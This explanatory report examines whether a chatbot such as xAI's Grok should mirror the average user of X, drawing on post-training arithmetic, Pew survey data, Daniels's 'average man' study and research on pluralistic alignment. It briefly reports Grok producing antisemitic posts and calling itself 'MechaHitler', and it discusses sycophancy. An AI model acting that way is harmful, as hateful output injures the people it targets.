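# Should a chatbot mirror the average user of its platform?

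## The proposal and the argument for it

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched in November 2023 on X, the social platform formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owns. Like its rivals, it runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast collection of existing text. Unlike them, it is part of a social platform, where it draws on users' posts and now replies in public when a user tags it. This raises the question of whether such a chatbot should answer as the platform's users would. Their answers would then be its design target, meaning what a developer tries to make a model's behaviour match and judges the model against.

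Shortly after the launch, a commentary in The Conversation attributed roughly that ambition to Musk. The commentators wrote that he wanted a chatbot that says what it "thinks" ("or rather, what the average user thinks"), which would make Grok the "average Joe" of X. They were discussing Musk's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan on 31 October 2023, and press accounts of the interview confirm much of what they report. According to NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter*, Musk said he had bought the platform to stop a "mind virus", his term for left-wing thinking. Wright (2023), in *Elon Musk*, reported his remark that ChatGPT, rival company OpenAI's chatbot, was "pretty woke". The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) reported his worry that developers might "implicitly" program a machine with destructive values. None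 of the three accounts contains a remark about an average user. News reports of a long podcast omit a good deal, but the commentators do not quote Musk on the point either, and the phrase is their own interpretation.

xAI and Musk have stated a different aim. In April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned a "maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes the purpose as helping humanity towards "understanding and knowledge", with tools that people of all backgrounds and political views would find useful. The wording has changed little since: when the company released a test version of Grok 4.20, a spokesperson told Fox News that its engineers had built the model "to pursue maximum truth".

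But truth does not settle how a chatbot should answer every question. Whether a country should admit fewer immigrants depends partly on what immigration does to wages, rents and public budgets, which evidence can help determine. It also depends on how much the interests of newcomers should count relative to those of residents, and two people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about that. A developer who aims only at truth has no obvious instruction to give the chatbot for this second part. Mirroring the average user is one possible instruction, so the idea is worth examining even though xAI never adopted it.

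In this report, mirroring means giving the answers that a chosen group of people would give, because that group would give them. A chatbot that weighs the evidence and happens to agree with most of the group is not mirroring it. Mirroring also differs from sycophancy, which is telling individual users what they seem to want to hear. A chatbot that mirrored the average user would give a supporter and an opponent of immigration the same answer, and at least one of them would dislike it.

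### How a chatbot comes to express opinions

A language model expresses an opinion, in the sense used here, when its answer to a contested question favours a side. Whether it holds opinions as a voter does is a separate question. Four stages can affect which side the answer favours. Two of them change the model itself, and two act only when it answers.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. After pretraining, the model gives some probability to every continuation of "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" Those probabilities depend on who wrote about immigration in the collection and how often. They depend just as much on the words that come before the question, since a model trained on many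 kinds of writer will continue a border-control campaigner's leaflet differently from a business editorial. Pretraining therefore produces a spread of opinions that shifts with context. Adding posts from X to the collection moves that spread towards what people write on X.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and from their choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In a common version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) such that

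probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

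Invented figures show how far this can move the immigration answer. Suppose that β is 1 and that, before the scoring begins, the model answers "yes, fewer" 45% of the time, answers "no, not fewer" 35% of the time, and lays out the arguments without a verdict the remaining 20%. If the reward model scores the answer without a verdict two points above both of the others, its share rises from 20% to about 65%. If the reward model instead scores "no, not fewer" one point above the other two, that answer rises from 35% to about 59% and overtakes "yes, fewer", even though the pretraining text hasn't changed. The raters' preferences, and the guidelines the developer gives them, can outweigh the lead that an opinion had in that text.

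The developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, without any training. Telling the model to give direct answers on controversial subjects makes a verdict on immigration more likely, and telling it to set out the main positions makes one less likely. The easiest way to attempt mirroring would be to write "answer as the average user of X would", but the answers would then depend on the model's own estimate of who that user is.

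Retrieval comes last. The chatbot looks up posts or web pages as it answers, and the model continues a text that now includes what the search found. Posts about immigration may lean heavily one way in the hours after a recent immigrant commits a crime, but not a week later, so the same model can give different answers on different days. xAI advertised live access to X as Grok's "unique and fundamental advantage". But according to The Conversation, when an early tester asked for a news summary and analysis of the American elections of 7 November 2023, Grok went through recent tweets on the topic instead.

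Disputes about political bias in chatbots are often about which stage of training caused it. Musk complained to Carlson that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "to be politically correct", which suggests post-training. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, OpenAI said it told its reviewers at that stage not to favour any political group. Then the psychologist Jordan Peterson found Grok "almost as woke" as ChatGPT. He blamed the academic writing in the training text and Musk blamed the internet at large, so both were now blaming pretraining. Grok's political answers have changed since then, but the first version did not sound like the users who were waiting for it, despite its owner's wishes and a stream of live posts. Anyone who wants a chatbot to speak for a platform faces the same difficulty.

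### What a chatbot could copy from users

The phrase "what the average user thinks" covers several different things that a chatbot could copy from its users, and the argument for copying differs for each.

Matching users' tone is the easiest part of the proposal to accept. A chatbot could answer the immigration question in the short, joking style of a reply on X and still give the same information as an encyclopedia. xAI modelled Grok's early tone on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction, rather than on the users, and promised wit and a "rebellious streak".

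Factual beliefs are different. The number of people who entered the country last year, for example, does not depend on what anyone on X believes. If most users have the number wrong, a chatbot that mirrors them will have it wrong too.

The commentators seem to have been thinking mainly of opinions on contested questions, such as whether the number of immigrants should be lower. Mirroring is most appealing here because statistics can't answer these questions. But such opinions are hard to separate from factual beliefs. Someone who wants fewer immigrants often also holds particular beliefs about crime or wages, and a model that learns the opinion from posts is likely to learn those beliefs too.

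A chatbot could also mirror its users' standards of what is acceptable, including which jokes pass, which words count as slurs, and which requests deserve a refusal. xAI advertised loose standards when it promised answers to "spicy questions" that other systems reject. Silicon UK's *Musk's xAI Launches 'Grok' Chatbot* describes a post Musk used to tease the launch, in which Grok responded jokingly to a request for a cocaine recipe. A user could want that tone and those standards without wanting the chatbot to share X users' opinions on immigration, or the reverse.

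A developer can try to copy some of these and leave out the rest, but posts combine them. An angry reply about immigration, for example, has a tone, makes a factual claim, expresses an opinion and reflects a sense of what one may say in public. A model trained on many such replies learns them all together.

### The argument in five premises

Neither xAI's launch post nor the commentary contains an argument for mirroring. The commentators doubted that most people need or even want such a tool. The argument below is a reconstruction of what a defender would have to believe.

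1. A chatbot cannot avoid expressing views on contested questions.
2. Its users' views have a better claim to be expressed than its developer's.
3. The users have an average view, and one model can express it.
4. The platform's posts are a way to obtain that view.
5. Expressing it does not cost too much in accuracy or safety.

So, the defender concludes, a chatbot on a social platform should say what the average user thinks.

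Users do ask chatbots for opinions. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. They also collected 41,735 English-language exchanges between August and November of that year and had another language model sort them by purpose. Its sorting agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 100 exchanges (Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Users asked for opinions or advice in 12.8% of the exchanges and for a fact-check in another 21.7%, sometimes to settle a dispute with each other.

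A chatbot can decline to give a verdict even when users demand one. Fox News described screenshots, some of them shared by Musk, of several chatbots answering the same questions. Asked for a yes or no on whether Donald Trump is racist, Grok answered "No", while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered neither yes nor no. Asked whether America is on stolen land, ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Gemini called the matter complex and Grok again answered "No". Screenshots selected by an interested party cannot be used to estimate how often a model answers in a given way, but these do show that declining is possible. The premise that a chatbot must express a view is therefore false if expressing a view means giving a verdict.

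A weaker reading is still defensible. Somebody has to decide which questions count as contested, which facts an answer on immigration mentions first, and whether similar requests get similar treatment. Musk was complaining about the last of these when he told Rogan that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Trump. If he was right, the refusal was itself partisan. But the weaker reading gives the proposal's defender less support, because a developer who can reduce the number of verdicts a chatbot gives also reduces the number of questions on which anyone needs the average user's opinion.

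The claim on behalf of users is appealing because the alternative, letting the developer decide, is unattractive. A developer is a private company with a small staff that is hardly a cross-section of the public, and its preferences can enter millions of conversations without anyone having voted for them. Musk raised a version of this worry with Rogan when he spoke of a philosophy "prevalent in San Francisco" finding its way into machines. But the premise compares users only with the developer. Even if users have the better claim of the two, a third party may have a better claim than either. That could be people with relevant expertise, the wider public that lives with the consequences, or each individual user, who may prefer to hear the arguments and choose. The defender must therefore show that the average user has a better claim than these rivals too.

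The average view of a platform's users is hard to define. The commentary does not say whether "average" means the mean, the median or the most common view, and these can be three different positions on immigration. It is also unclear whose views to count. Mei and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the people who called on Grok had posted at least 1,000 times, so the chatbot's users may differ from the platform's users as a whole.

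The proposal looks practical because a developer that owns or partners with a platform already has a huge, constantly updated record of what people write there. xAI was unusually well placed because Musk had moved to block rival companies from scraping X, while Grok had live access to it. Mei and colleagues note that xAI supplied Grok with the platform's data both in training and when it answered questions. But a record of what some people chose to post is not a survey of what users think. It misses someone who holds a mild view on immigration and never writes about it.

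xAI warned at the launch that Grok, like other models of its kind, could produce "false or contradictory information", and copying users adds their errors to the model's own. The commentators in The Conversation also worried about hate speech and weak moderation on X. That worry gained force in July 2025, when Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). The premise is only that the loss from mirroring users is small enough to accept, which may be true of copying their tone but false of copying their standards.

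The aim is sound only if it meets three requirements. First, the target must be definite enough that, for any given question, there is a fact about which answer would match it. Otherwise a developer cannot tell success from failure. Second, developers must be able to get close enough to the target, with the data and training methods they have, that the chatbot can fairly be said to mirror the average user. Third, the target must be worth reaching, meaning that a chatbot that matched it exactly would be good compared with what the same developer could have built instead. These requirements are independent. A clear and attainable average could still be a poor thing to copy, and a developer could not use an admirable one without some way of finding out what it was.

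## Who the average user is

The third premise of the argument for mirroring is that a platform's users have an average view and that one model can express it. Suppose every account holder on X chose a position on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means the country should admit far more immigrants, 5 means it should admit as many as now, and 10 means it should admit none. A developer with all these answers and a record of who posted what could still compute five different numbers and call each one the average user's view.

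### Five averages

A hypothetical platform with 1,000 users shows how much the five can differ. Of these users, 900 hold position 4 and post once a month, and 100 hold position 9 and post 100 times a month. Readers see each post from the second group five times as often as each post from the first.

| Quantity | How to find it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean view of account holders | Add up everyone's position and divide by the number of people | 4.5 |
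| Median view | Line people up by position and take the one in the middle | 4 |
| Most common view | Take the position that more people hold than any other | 4 |
| Average post | Give each post its author's position and take the mean over posts | about 8.6 |
| Average post weighted by views or likes | Do the same, but count a post once for every view or like | about 8.9 |

The mean view is (900 × 4 + 100 × 9) / 1,000, or 4.5. The quiet users write 900 posts and the active users write 10,000, so the average post is at (900 × 4 + 10,000 × 9) / 10,900, or about 8.6. Counting each of the active users' posts five times gives (900 × 4 + 50,000 × 9) / 50,900, or about 8.9. A chatbot that matched the mean account holder would lean slightly towards admitting more immigrants. One that matched the average post would argue for closing the border almost completely, even though nine users in ten hold position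 4. Training a model mainly on popular posts steers it towards the last of the five numbers, whether or not the developer intends it.

The gap between the mean view and the average post has an exact form:

average post = mean view + (covariance of posts and view) / (mean number of posts).

The covariance measures how far posting more goes with a higher position on the scale. Here it is 44.55 and the mean number of posts is 10.9, so the gap between the average post and the mean view is about 4.1 points. If the active users had held the same mix of positions as everyone else, the covariance would have been zero and the average post would have matched the mean view, however much they wrote. Evidence that a few people write most of the posts therefore doesn't show that posts misrepresent users' opinions, unless those people also think differently from the rest.

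Even when we count people instead of posts, the average could be the mean, the median or the most common view. The median and the most common view are the same in the example, but if 350 users held position 2, 250 held position 5 and 400 held position 9, the mean would be 5.55, the median 5 and the most common view 9. Each is a good match in a different sense. The most common view exactly matches the largest number of users. The median minimizes the total distance between the answer and the users' positions. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so one user who is four points away counts as much as sixteen who are one point away. When people choose between candidates in an election, the options have no natural order or spacing, so only the most common view exists.

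### The people on the platform

All five numbers also depend on who is on the platform. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 American adults between February and June 2025, 21% said they ever use X and 26% said they ever use Reddit (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*). In a separate survey of 5,123 adults, only 10% said they used X every day. Together, the surveys suggest that fewer than half of the Americans who use X are there on a typical day.

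The users of X and Reddit are not a cross-section of the public. Men were more likely than women to use both platforms. On X, 15% of men and 6% of women visited every day, as did 18% of adults under 30 and 4% of those aged 65 or over. About 40% of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15% of adults with no education beyond high school. A defender of mirroring wants the chatbot to speak for the platform's users, not the country, so these figures don't count against mirroring as such. But the defender does need to define "users", because an average over everyone who ever opens X gives more weight to women and older people than an average over daily visitors does.

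The population also changes. Gottfried and Park found that 24% of Republicans and people who lean Republican used X in 2025, compared with 19% on the Democratic side. Two years earlier, the figures were 20% for Republicans and 26% for Democrats. A reversal like this can come entirely from people joining and leaving, so the average user's view on immigration can change a lot without anyone changing their mind. A developer who works from an archive of posts then has to decide whether to count people who have left. If they aren't counted, the platform's owner regains some of the influence that mirroring was supposed to take away, because decisions about moderation, prices or which posts to recommend affect who stays.

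A developer could instead count only the people who talk to the chatbot. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. They found that 76.8% of the users appeared only once, and the most active 1% accounted for 8.56% of the activity. Some of the people who appeared once probably asked Grok more often, since a random sample leaves out many exchanges. Even so, requests to Grok seem to be spread over many more people than posts on X are. This makes the chatbot's users easier to average fairly than the people who post, but requests are a poor source of opinions. For example, a person who asks Grok whether a claim about immigrants is true has not said how many immigrants the country should admit.

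### The people who write the posts

A small share of X's users write most of its posts. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site in the Elon Musk era* (2023) linked survey answers to the accounts of 1,002 American adults and collected 620,116 of their tweets from January 2022 to April 2023. After Musk bought the platform in October 2022, the most active fifth of these users wrote 98% of the group's tweets. Posting was already concentrated before he bought it; in the summer of 2021, Pew found that the top quarter had written 97%. An earlier Pew study, quoted in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *10% of Twitter Users Create 80% of the Tweets*, found that the median user in the top tenth wrote 138 tweets a month, while the median user among the rest wrote two. The invented example's ratio of 100 to 1 is somewhat larger than this ratio of 69 to 1.

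Whether the heavy posters thought differently is harder to establish. Pew's 2023 analysis found that 61% of them were Democrats or leaned that way. Around then, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used the platform. If the two parties have roughly equal numbers of followers nationally, Democrats would have made up about 57% of the platform's partisans. Judged by party, the heavy posters were therefore only a little to the left of the people who rarely posted. This gives some support to the case for mirroring, at least for 2023. The platform's party balance has since reversed, and the analysis cannot show which side writes most of the posts now.

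But party is a coarse measure of opinion, since a mild and a furious opponent of immigration can vote for the same candidate. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) reviews psychology and political science research on social norms, a group's shared sense of what its members do and approve of. It argues that the norms people encounter on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that this leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others in their own group think. Van Bavel's summary, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, is that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets and that the platforms amplify the most extreme voices while muting moderate ones. If that is right, the average post is least reliable on politics, where mirroring looked most attractive. However, the paper contains no new measurements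 and mainly compares life online with life offline. A defender of mirroring can accept that X is more extreme than the country, but the proposal is weakened if the loudest users of X are more extreme than its other users.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, a study of Reddit, although it deals with abusive language rather than political views. They used an existing dataset in which a program had estimated what share of readers would find each comment severely toxic, meaning hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one comment that scored above 90%, and those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, toxic or not. With a threshold of 50%, which includes milder rudeness, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%.

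Lee and colleagues also asked 295 Americans to estimate these numbers. On average, respondents guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of the content, which is close to the truth, and that 38% of accounts were toxic, which is more than ten times too high. They assumed that toxic accounts' share of users was similar to their share of content. A developer who assumes that the average post represents the average user makes the same mistake.

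Inferring opinions from posts can add another error. William J. Brady, who studies moral outrage online, asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, then had other people judge the same messages. The readers inferred more outrage than the users reported. In the invented example, each post shows its author's true position, but a real developer has only the words. If a program rates the words as people do, it may record a user at 7 as a 9. The average could then be distorted even if everyone posted equally often.

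A developer who owns the platform can correct part of this. Since X has a record of which account wrote each post, xAI could average each account's posts and then give every account equal weight. In the invented example, this brings the figure from 8.6 back to 4.5. But the average still leaves out people who don't post publicly. Of the 1,002 users in Pew's 2023 sample, only 639 had a public account and tweeted at least once in more than 15 months, so over a third left no public text to count. No weighting can recover their views, and the best a developer can do is assume that they resemble users of the same age, sex or party who do post publicly.

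Developers often delete duplicate text before training, which can also shift the average. In Pew's sample, half of Democrats' tweets were retweets, which repeat someone else's post, while 61% of Republicans' tweets were replies. Deleting retweets from this sample would remove half of Democrats' tweets but at most 39% of Republicans', moving the average post to the right.

The number of posts is a bad measure of how much someone cares, though a defender might argue that heavy posters deserve more weight because they care more. Strength of feeling is reasonable to consider, and democracies do so whenever turnout matters. But when posts are counted, someone who thinks hard about immigration and writes one careful post a month gets about a hundredth of the weight of someone who posts slogans three times a day. The premise that users have a better claim than the developer is also much less appealing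 if "users" means the most active fifth.

### Automated accounts and other languages

Some of the text on X has no human author, including Grok's own replies. In one week of August 2025, 7.1 million posts called on Grok, so it may write as many as a million posts a day. An average over all posts would therefore include Grok's output among the opinions it is supposed to copy. Bobek and colleagues had to exclude threads that Grok had started and replies from other automated accounts, such as the rival chatbot AskPerplexity. Pew's researchers checked each account in their sample and removed those that belonged to institutions or products. That is possible for a thousand accounts, but a platform with millions must rely on software, which will miss some bots and wrongly remove some people. Weighting posts by likes would reduce Grok's influence on the average, because the median Grok reply in Bobek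 and colleagues' data received 44 views and no likes. It would help less with bots in general, which can like posts as well as write them.

The human users also speak different languages and live in different countries. English accounted for 48.9% of the requests in the same data, followed by Spanish at 9.3%, Portuguese at 6.8%, Hindi at 6.3% and Arabic at 5.3%. These are shares of requests to Grok, not of all posts, but they show that a chatbot fitted to American opinion would represent a minority of the people who consult it.

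The questions differ too. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025. Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and relations between Turks and Kurds were among the most frequent topics, although the collection leans heavily towards English. One user asked Grok which of three candidates it would choose as a Nigerian voter, and Grok narrowly favoured Peter Obi. Most users of X presumably have no opinion on this, so if the developer counts them, the most common view is "don't know". If the developer counts only Nigerians, it is mirroring the average Nigerian user of X instead of the average user, and it needs a rule for when to narrow the group this way. It also needs a rule for questions like "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?", because "the country" is a different place for a user in Lagos and a user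 in Lisbon.

### Average on everything at once

Even if the developer settles all of this and finds the mean view of the right people on every question, those views together may describe nobody. The classic demonstration is *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a short technical note for the United States Air Force that used the body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel. Daniels chose ten measurements that matter for clothing design and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that covers the middle 25 to 30% of the group. For height, the band ran from about 174 to 178 centimetres.

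Then he eliminated the men who weren't average, one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. Twenty-eight men remained after five measurements, two after nine, and none after ten.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If the ten measurements were independent, the share of men who are average on all of them would be the product of the ten separate shares, or about one man in 350,000 using Daniels's figures. Real measurements are related, so men are eliminated more slowly. For example, 47% of the men with average height and chest had average sleeves, compared with 31% of all the men. But the relation was too weak for any man to be average on all ten.

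Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on newer data with a slightly wider band. Three of 6,068 American military personnel fell within the band on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians did. So people who are average in everything can exist, but they are very rare. The three were all men, and no woman in the military sample got past the sixth measurement. About two thirds of that sample were men, so its combined mean was closer to a typical man's body than to a typical woman's. Similarly, when a developer pools the opinions of two groups of unequal size, the average is closer to the typical opinion of the larger group.

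Opinions differ from bodies in that people who agree about immigration often agree about taxes and policing too, because parties offer these views as a package. This makes it more common for two people to agree on ten questions, but not for people to be near the mean. If half of the users hold position 2 on every question and the other half hold position 8, the mean is 5 on every question and nobody is near it on any of them.

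### Whether the target has to be a person

One could reply that a design target need not be a real person. Planners can use an average household of 2.5 people to estimate a town's demand for water, although no household has 2.5 people. In *The Measure of Man*, the industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss drew standing male figures at the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of the population so that products could accommodate 95% of American men. The figures serve that purpose even if no man has all the measurements of any one of them.

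The reply is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that Daniels's result does not refute mirroring. A cockpit has to fit all of a pilot's dimensions at once, whereas a chatbot usually answers one question at a time. If most users are near 4 on immigration, an answer at 4 suits most of them, even if they disagree about everything else.

Mirroring the average user works only if opinions on the question cluster around one point. In the first example, none of the 1,000 users held the mean opinion of 4.5, but 900 of them were half a point away and would probably not have noticed the difference. If users form two camps at 2 and 8, an answer at 5 is three points away from all of them. Water use adds up across households, so the planner's mean gives the right total whatever the spread, but opinions do not add up, and each user reads the answer alone.

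A user who hears from the chatbot that the country should admit slightly more immigrants is likely to ask why. Some people who hold this position think the economy needs workers, and others think the country has a duty to refugees. A developer can average users' positions but not their reasons, so the chatbot must choose one group's reasons or make up a mixture that no user holds. In longer conversations, the most common views on several connected questions can also contradict one another.

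So the reply works for a question that can be considered separately from others and on which the relevant users mostly agree, provided the developer has counted people and not posts. Many matters of taste and manners may meet these conditions. Immigration is a much less promising case, because the public is divided on it and every answer raises another question. For such cases, Daniels advised designing for a range. He pointed out that a doorway built for a man of average height makes everyone taller stoop, but one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of the airmen walk through upright. A chatbot could similarly set out the range of positions that users hold, though it would then no longer be saying what the average user thinks.

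## What it takes for a model to mirror a group

Even after a developer has settled whose views count and surveyed those people properly, the third premise requires that one model can express what they think. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In the survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose better access to education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income, and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs. A developer could make a chatbot reflect these figures in several ways.

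### Four behaviours

The chatbot could give the majority answer, which means naming the single most common choice every time. It could match the distribution, giving each answer as often as the group gives it, as if a randomly chosen user were replying. It could describe the spread by reporting which views people hold and how common each one is. Or it could agree with the person in the chat, working out what that user thinks and repeating it. If 1,000 users whose own views follow the survey put the question to the chatbot, this is what they would read:

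| Behaviour | What the 1,000 users read | Users who read their own view |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the majority answer | All read that a higher minimum wage is best | 550 |
| Matching the distribution | About 550 read minimum wage, 200 education, 150 basic income and 100 lower taxes | About 375 |
| Describing the spread | All read a summary of the four views and their shares | 1,000, each alongside three other views |
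| Agreeing with the person | 550 read minimum wage, 200 education, 150 basic income and 100 lower taxes | 1,000 |

The total is 375 because, when the chatbot draws its answers at random, just over 300 of the 550 supporters of a higher minimum wage get an answer they agree with, as do just over 70 of the other users. Matching the distribution copies the group more faithfully, but fewer of its members read something they agree with.

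It also makes the chatbot inconsistent. A user who asks twice has a 62.5% chance of getting a different answer the second time, and in a longer conversation the chatbot might recommend a higher minimum wage in one reply and tax cuts for the wealthy in the next. A developer could prevent this by picking one simulated user at the start of each conversation and keeping to that user's views. But the chatbot would then express the views of one random user, which may be far from the platform's average.

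Giving the majority answer and matching the distribution both count as mirroring, because in both cases the group's answers determine the chatbot's. Describing the spread of answers is a factual claim about the group, which a chatbot can make without endorsing any of the views. Agreeing with each user is sycophancy, but it produces the same totals as matching the distribution, so a developer has to check who received which answer to tell the two apart.

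The phrase "what the average user thinks" best describes the majority answer because it suggests a single view. When the options have no order, as with these four policies, that view can only be the most common one.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give any particular answer as the population it represents. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable here if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model takes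 on a given perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a school of thought.

Describing the spread is close to Overton pluralism, but an Overton-pluralistic reply could list the four policies without saying that one has more than five times the support of another. Sorensen and colleagues worry that such replies create a false balance, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has. Somebody must also decide how much support makes an answer reasonable. If the threshold were 15%, the reply would leave out lower taxes on the wealthy unless there was evidence for that policy.

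Steering can produce several of the four behaviours. An instruction to "answer as the average user of X would" steers the model towards a group, but because the group's members disagree, the instruction doesn't settle whether the model should give the majority answer or match the distribution of answers. Steering towards the person in the chat produces agreement with that person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism. This category includes both a chatbot that gives arguments from a socialist viewpoint when a user asks for them and one that guesses a user's politics and adjusts its answers to suit them. Only the second is sycophantic.

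Giving everyone the majority answer is neither Overton-pluralistic nor distributionally pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues criticized a similar practice in common training methods, which fit models to an average of human preferences and treat disagreement around it as noise. They do not claim that matching a distribution is always better, since it repeats harmful views in proportion to how common they are and is a poor fit for settings such as customer service, where a company needs predictable replies.

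### Measuring the match

To judge how well a model mirrors a group, a developer needs a measure. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced one that compares the shares of people choosing each answer with the probabilities that a model gives to the same answers. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Each move counts as the share moved multiplied by the number of places it travels along the scale of answers. For a question with N possible answers, leaving out refusals, the score is

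match = 1 − distance / (N − 1).

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers average it over all the questions.

The measure requires ordered answers. Suppose a survey asks how much immigration should fall, and 55% of users answer "a great deal", 20% "a fair amount", 15% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always gives the majority answer puts 100% on "a great deal". Matching the users' shares would mean moving 20% one place, 15% two places and 10% three places, so the distance is 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.80. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of about 0.73. A model that matches the distribution scores 1, and one that always answers "not at all" scores about 0.27.

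A model that picks one of the four answers at random scores about 0.77, slightly better than the model that gives the majority answer. On divided questions, false certainty lowers the score more than ignorance does, and a score of 0.75 isn't evidence that a model has any information about the group. When nearly everyone agrees, giving the majority answer scores much better than guessing.

### Early models and American opinion

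Santurkar and colleagues applied the measure to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. OpenAI's post-trained models did worse than its pretrained ones. For closeness to political moderates, for example, the pretrained model davinci scored 0.792 and the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The pretrained models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while the post-trained ones were closest to liberal, educated and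 wealthier Americans.

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its top answers largely matched the most common views of liberals and moderates, so someone who checked only those answers would have called it a good representative of Democrats, even though it didn't reproduce their disagreements.

The researchers also tried steering, asking models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. They described each group in three ways and, for each question, kept whichever description worked best. This was a generous test of the easiest way to make a model mirror a group, an instruction in the system prompt. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group they were asked to represent, but the groups that a model had represented poorly were still represented less well than the others.

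These results are now old, and they concern American answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model writes in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues also warned developers against simply maximizing the score, because a model would score higher for matching a group's racist views.

### What post-training does to disagreement

Later models showed the same loss of diversity. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on seven sets of questions with known correct distributions of answers. The post-trained version was further from the correct distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was an artificial task about random draws. On opinion questions from many countries, the Gemma model's divergence from people's answers rose from 0.094 before post-training to 0.270 after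 it, where 0 is a perfect match. This is probably partly because training on raters' choices can turn a moderate lead for one answer into near certainty.

This loss can be avoided. The same researchers trained the pretrained models further on material from more than 40 sources, much of it showing how different people answer the same question. In all but one comparison, the resulting models matched the correct distribution at least as closely as the pretrained ones did. However, they generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests of ability. A company that used this method to make a chatbot match its users' disagreements might therefore have to accept a less capable assistant.

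Post-training does less damage, and often helps, where people largely agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and more. A model scores 0 if it gives every option an equal share and 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly. In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement and lowered it on the most divisive ones.

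The researchers measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. The benefit of post-training vanished at around 0.8. The inequality survey scored 0.84, slightly above that, where post-training hurts. However, Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages but took the pretrained models' percentages from their probabilities, so the comparison is partly between two methods of getting answers.

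The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. The top models were also less accurate about particular groups than about general populations, especially groups defined by religious practice or political ideology. A platform's users are also a particular group, and no national survey describes them.

### Estimating the spread and reproducing it

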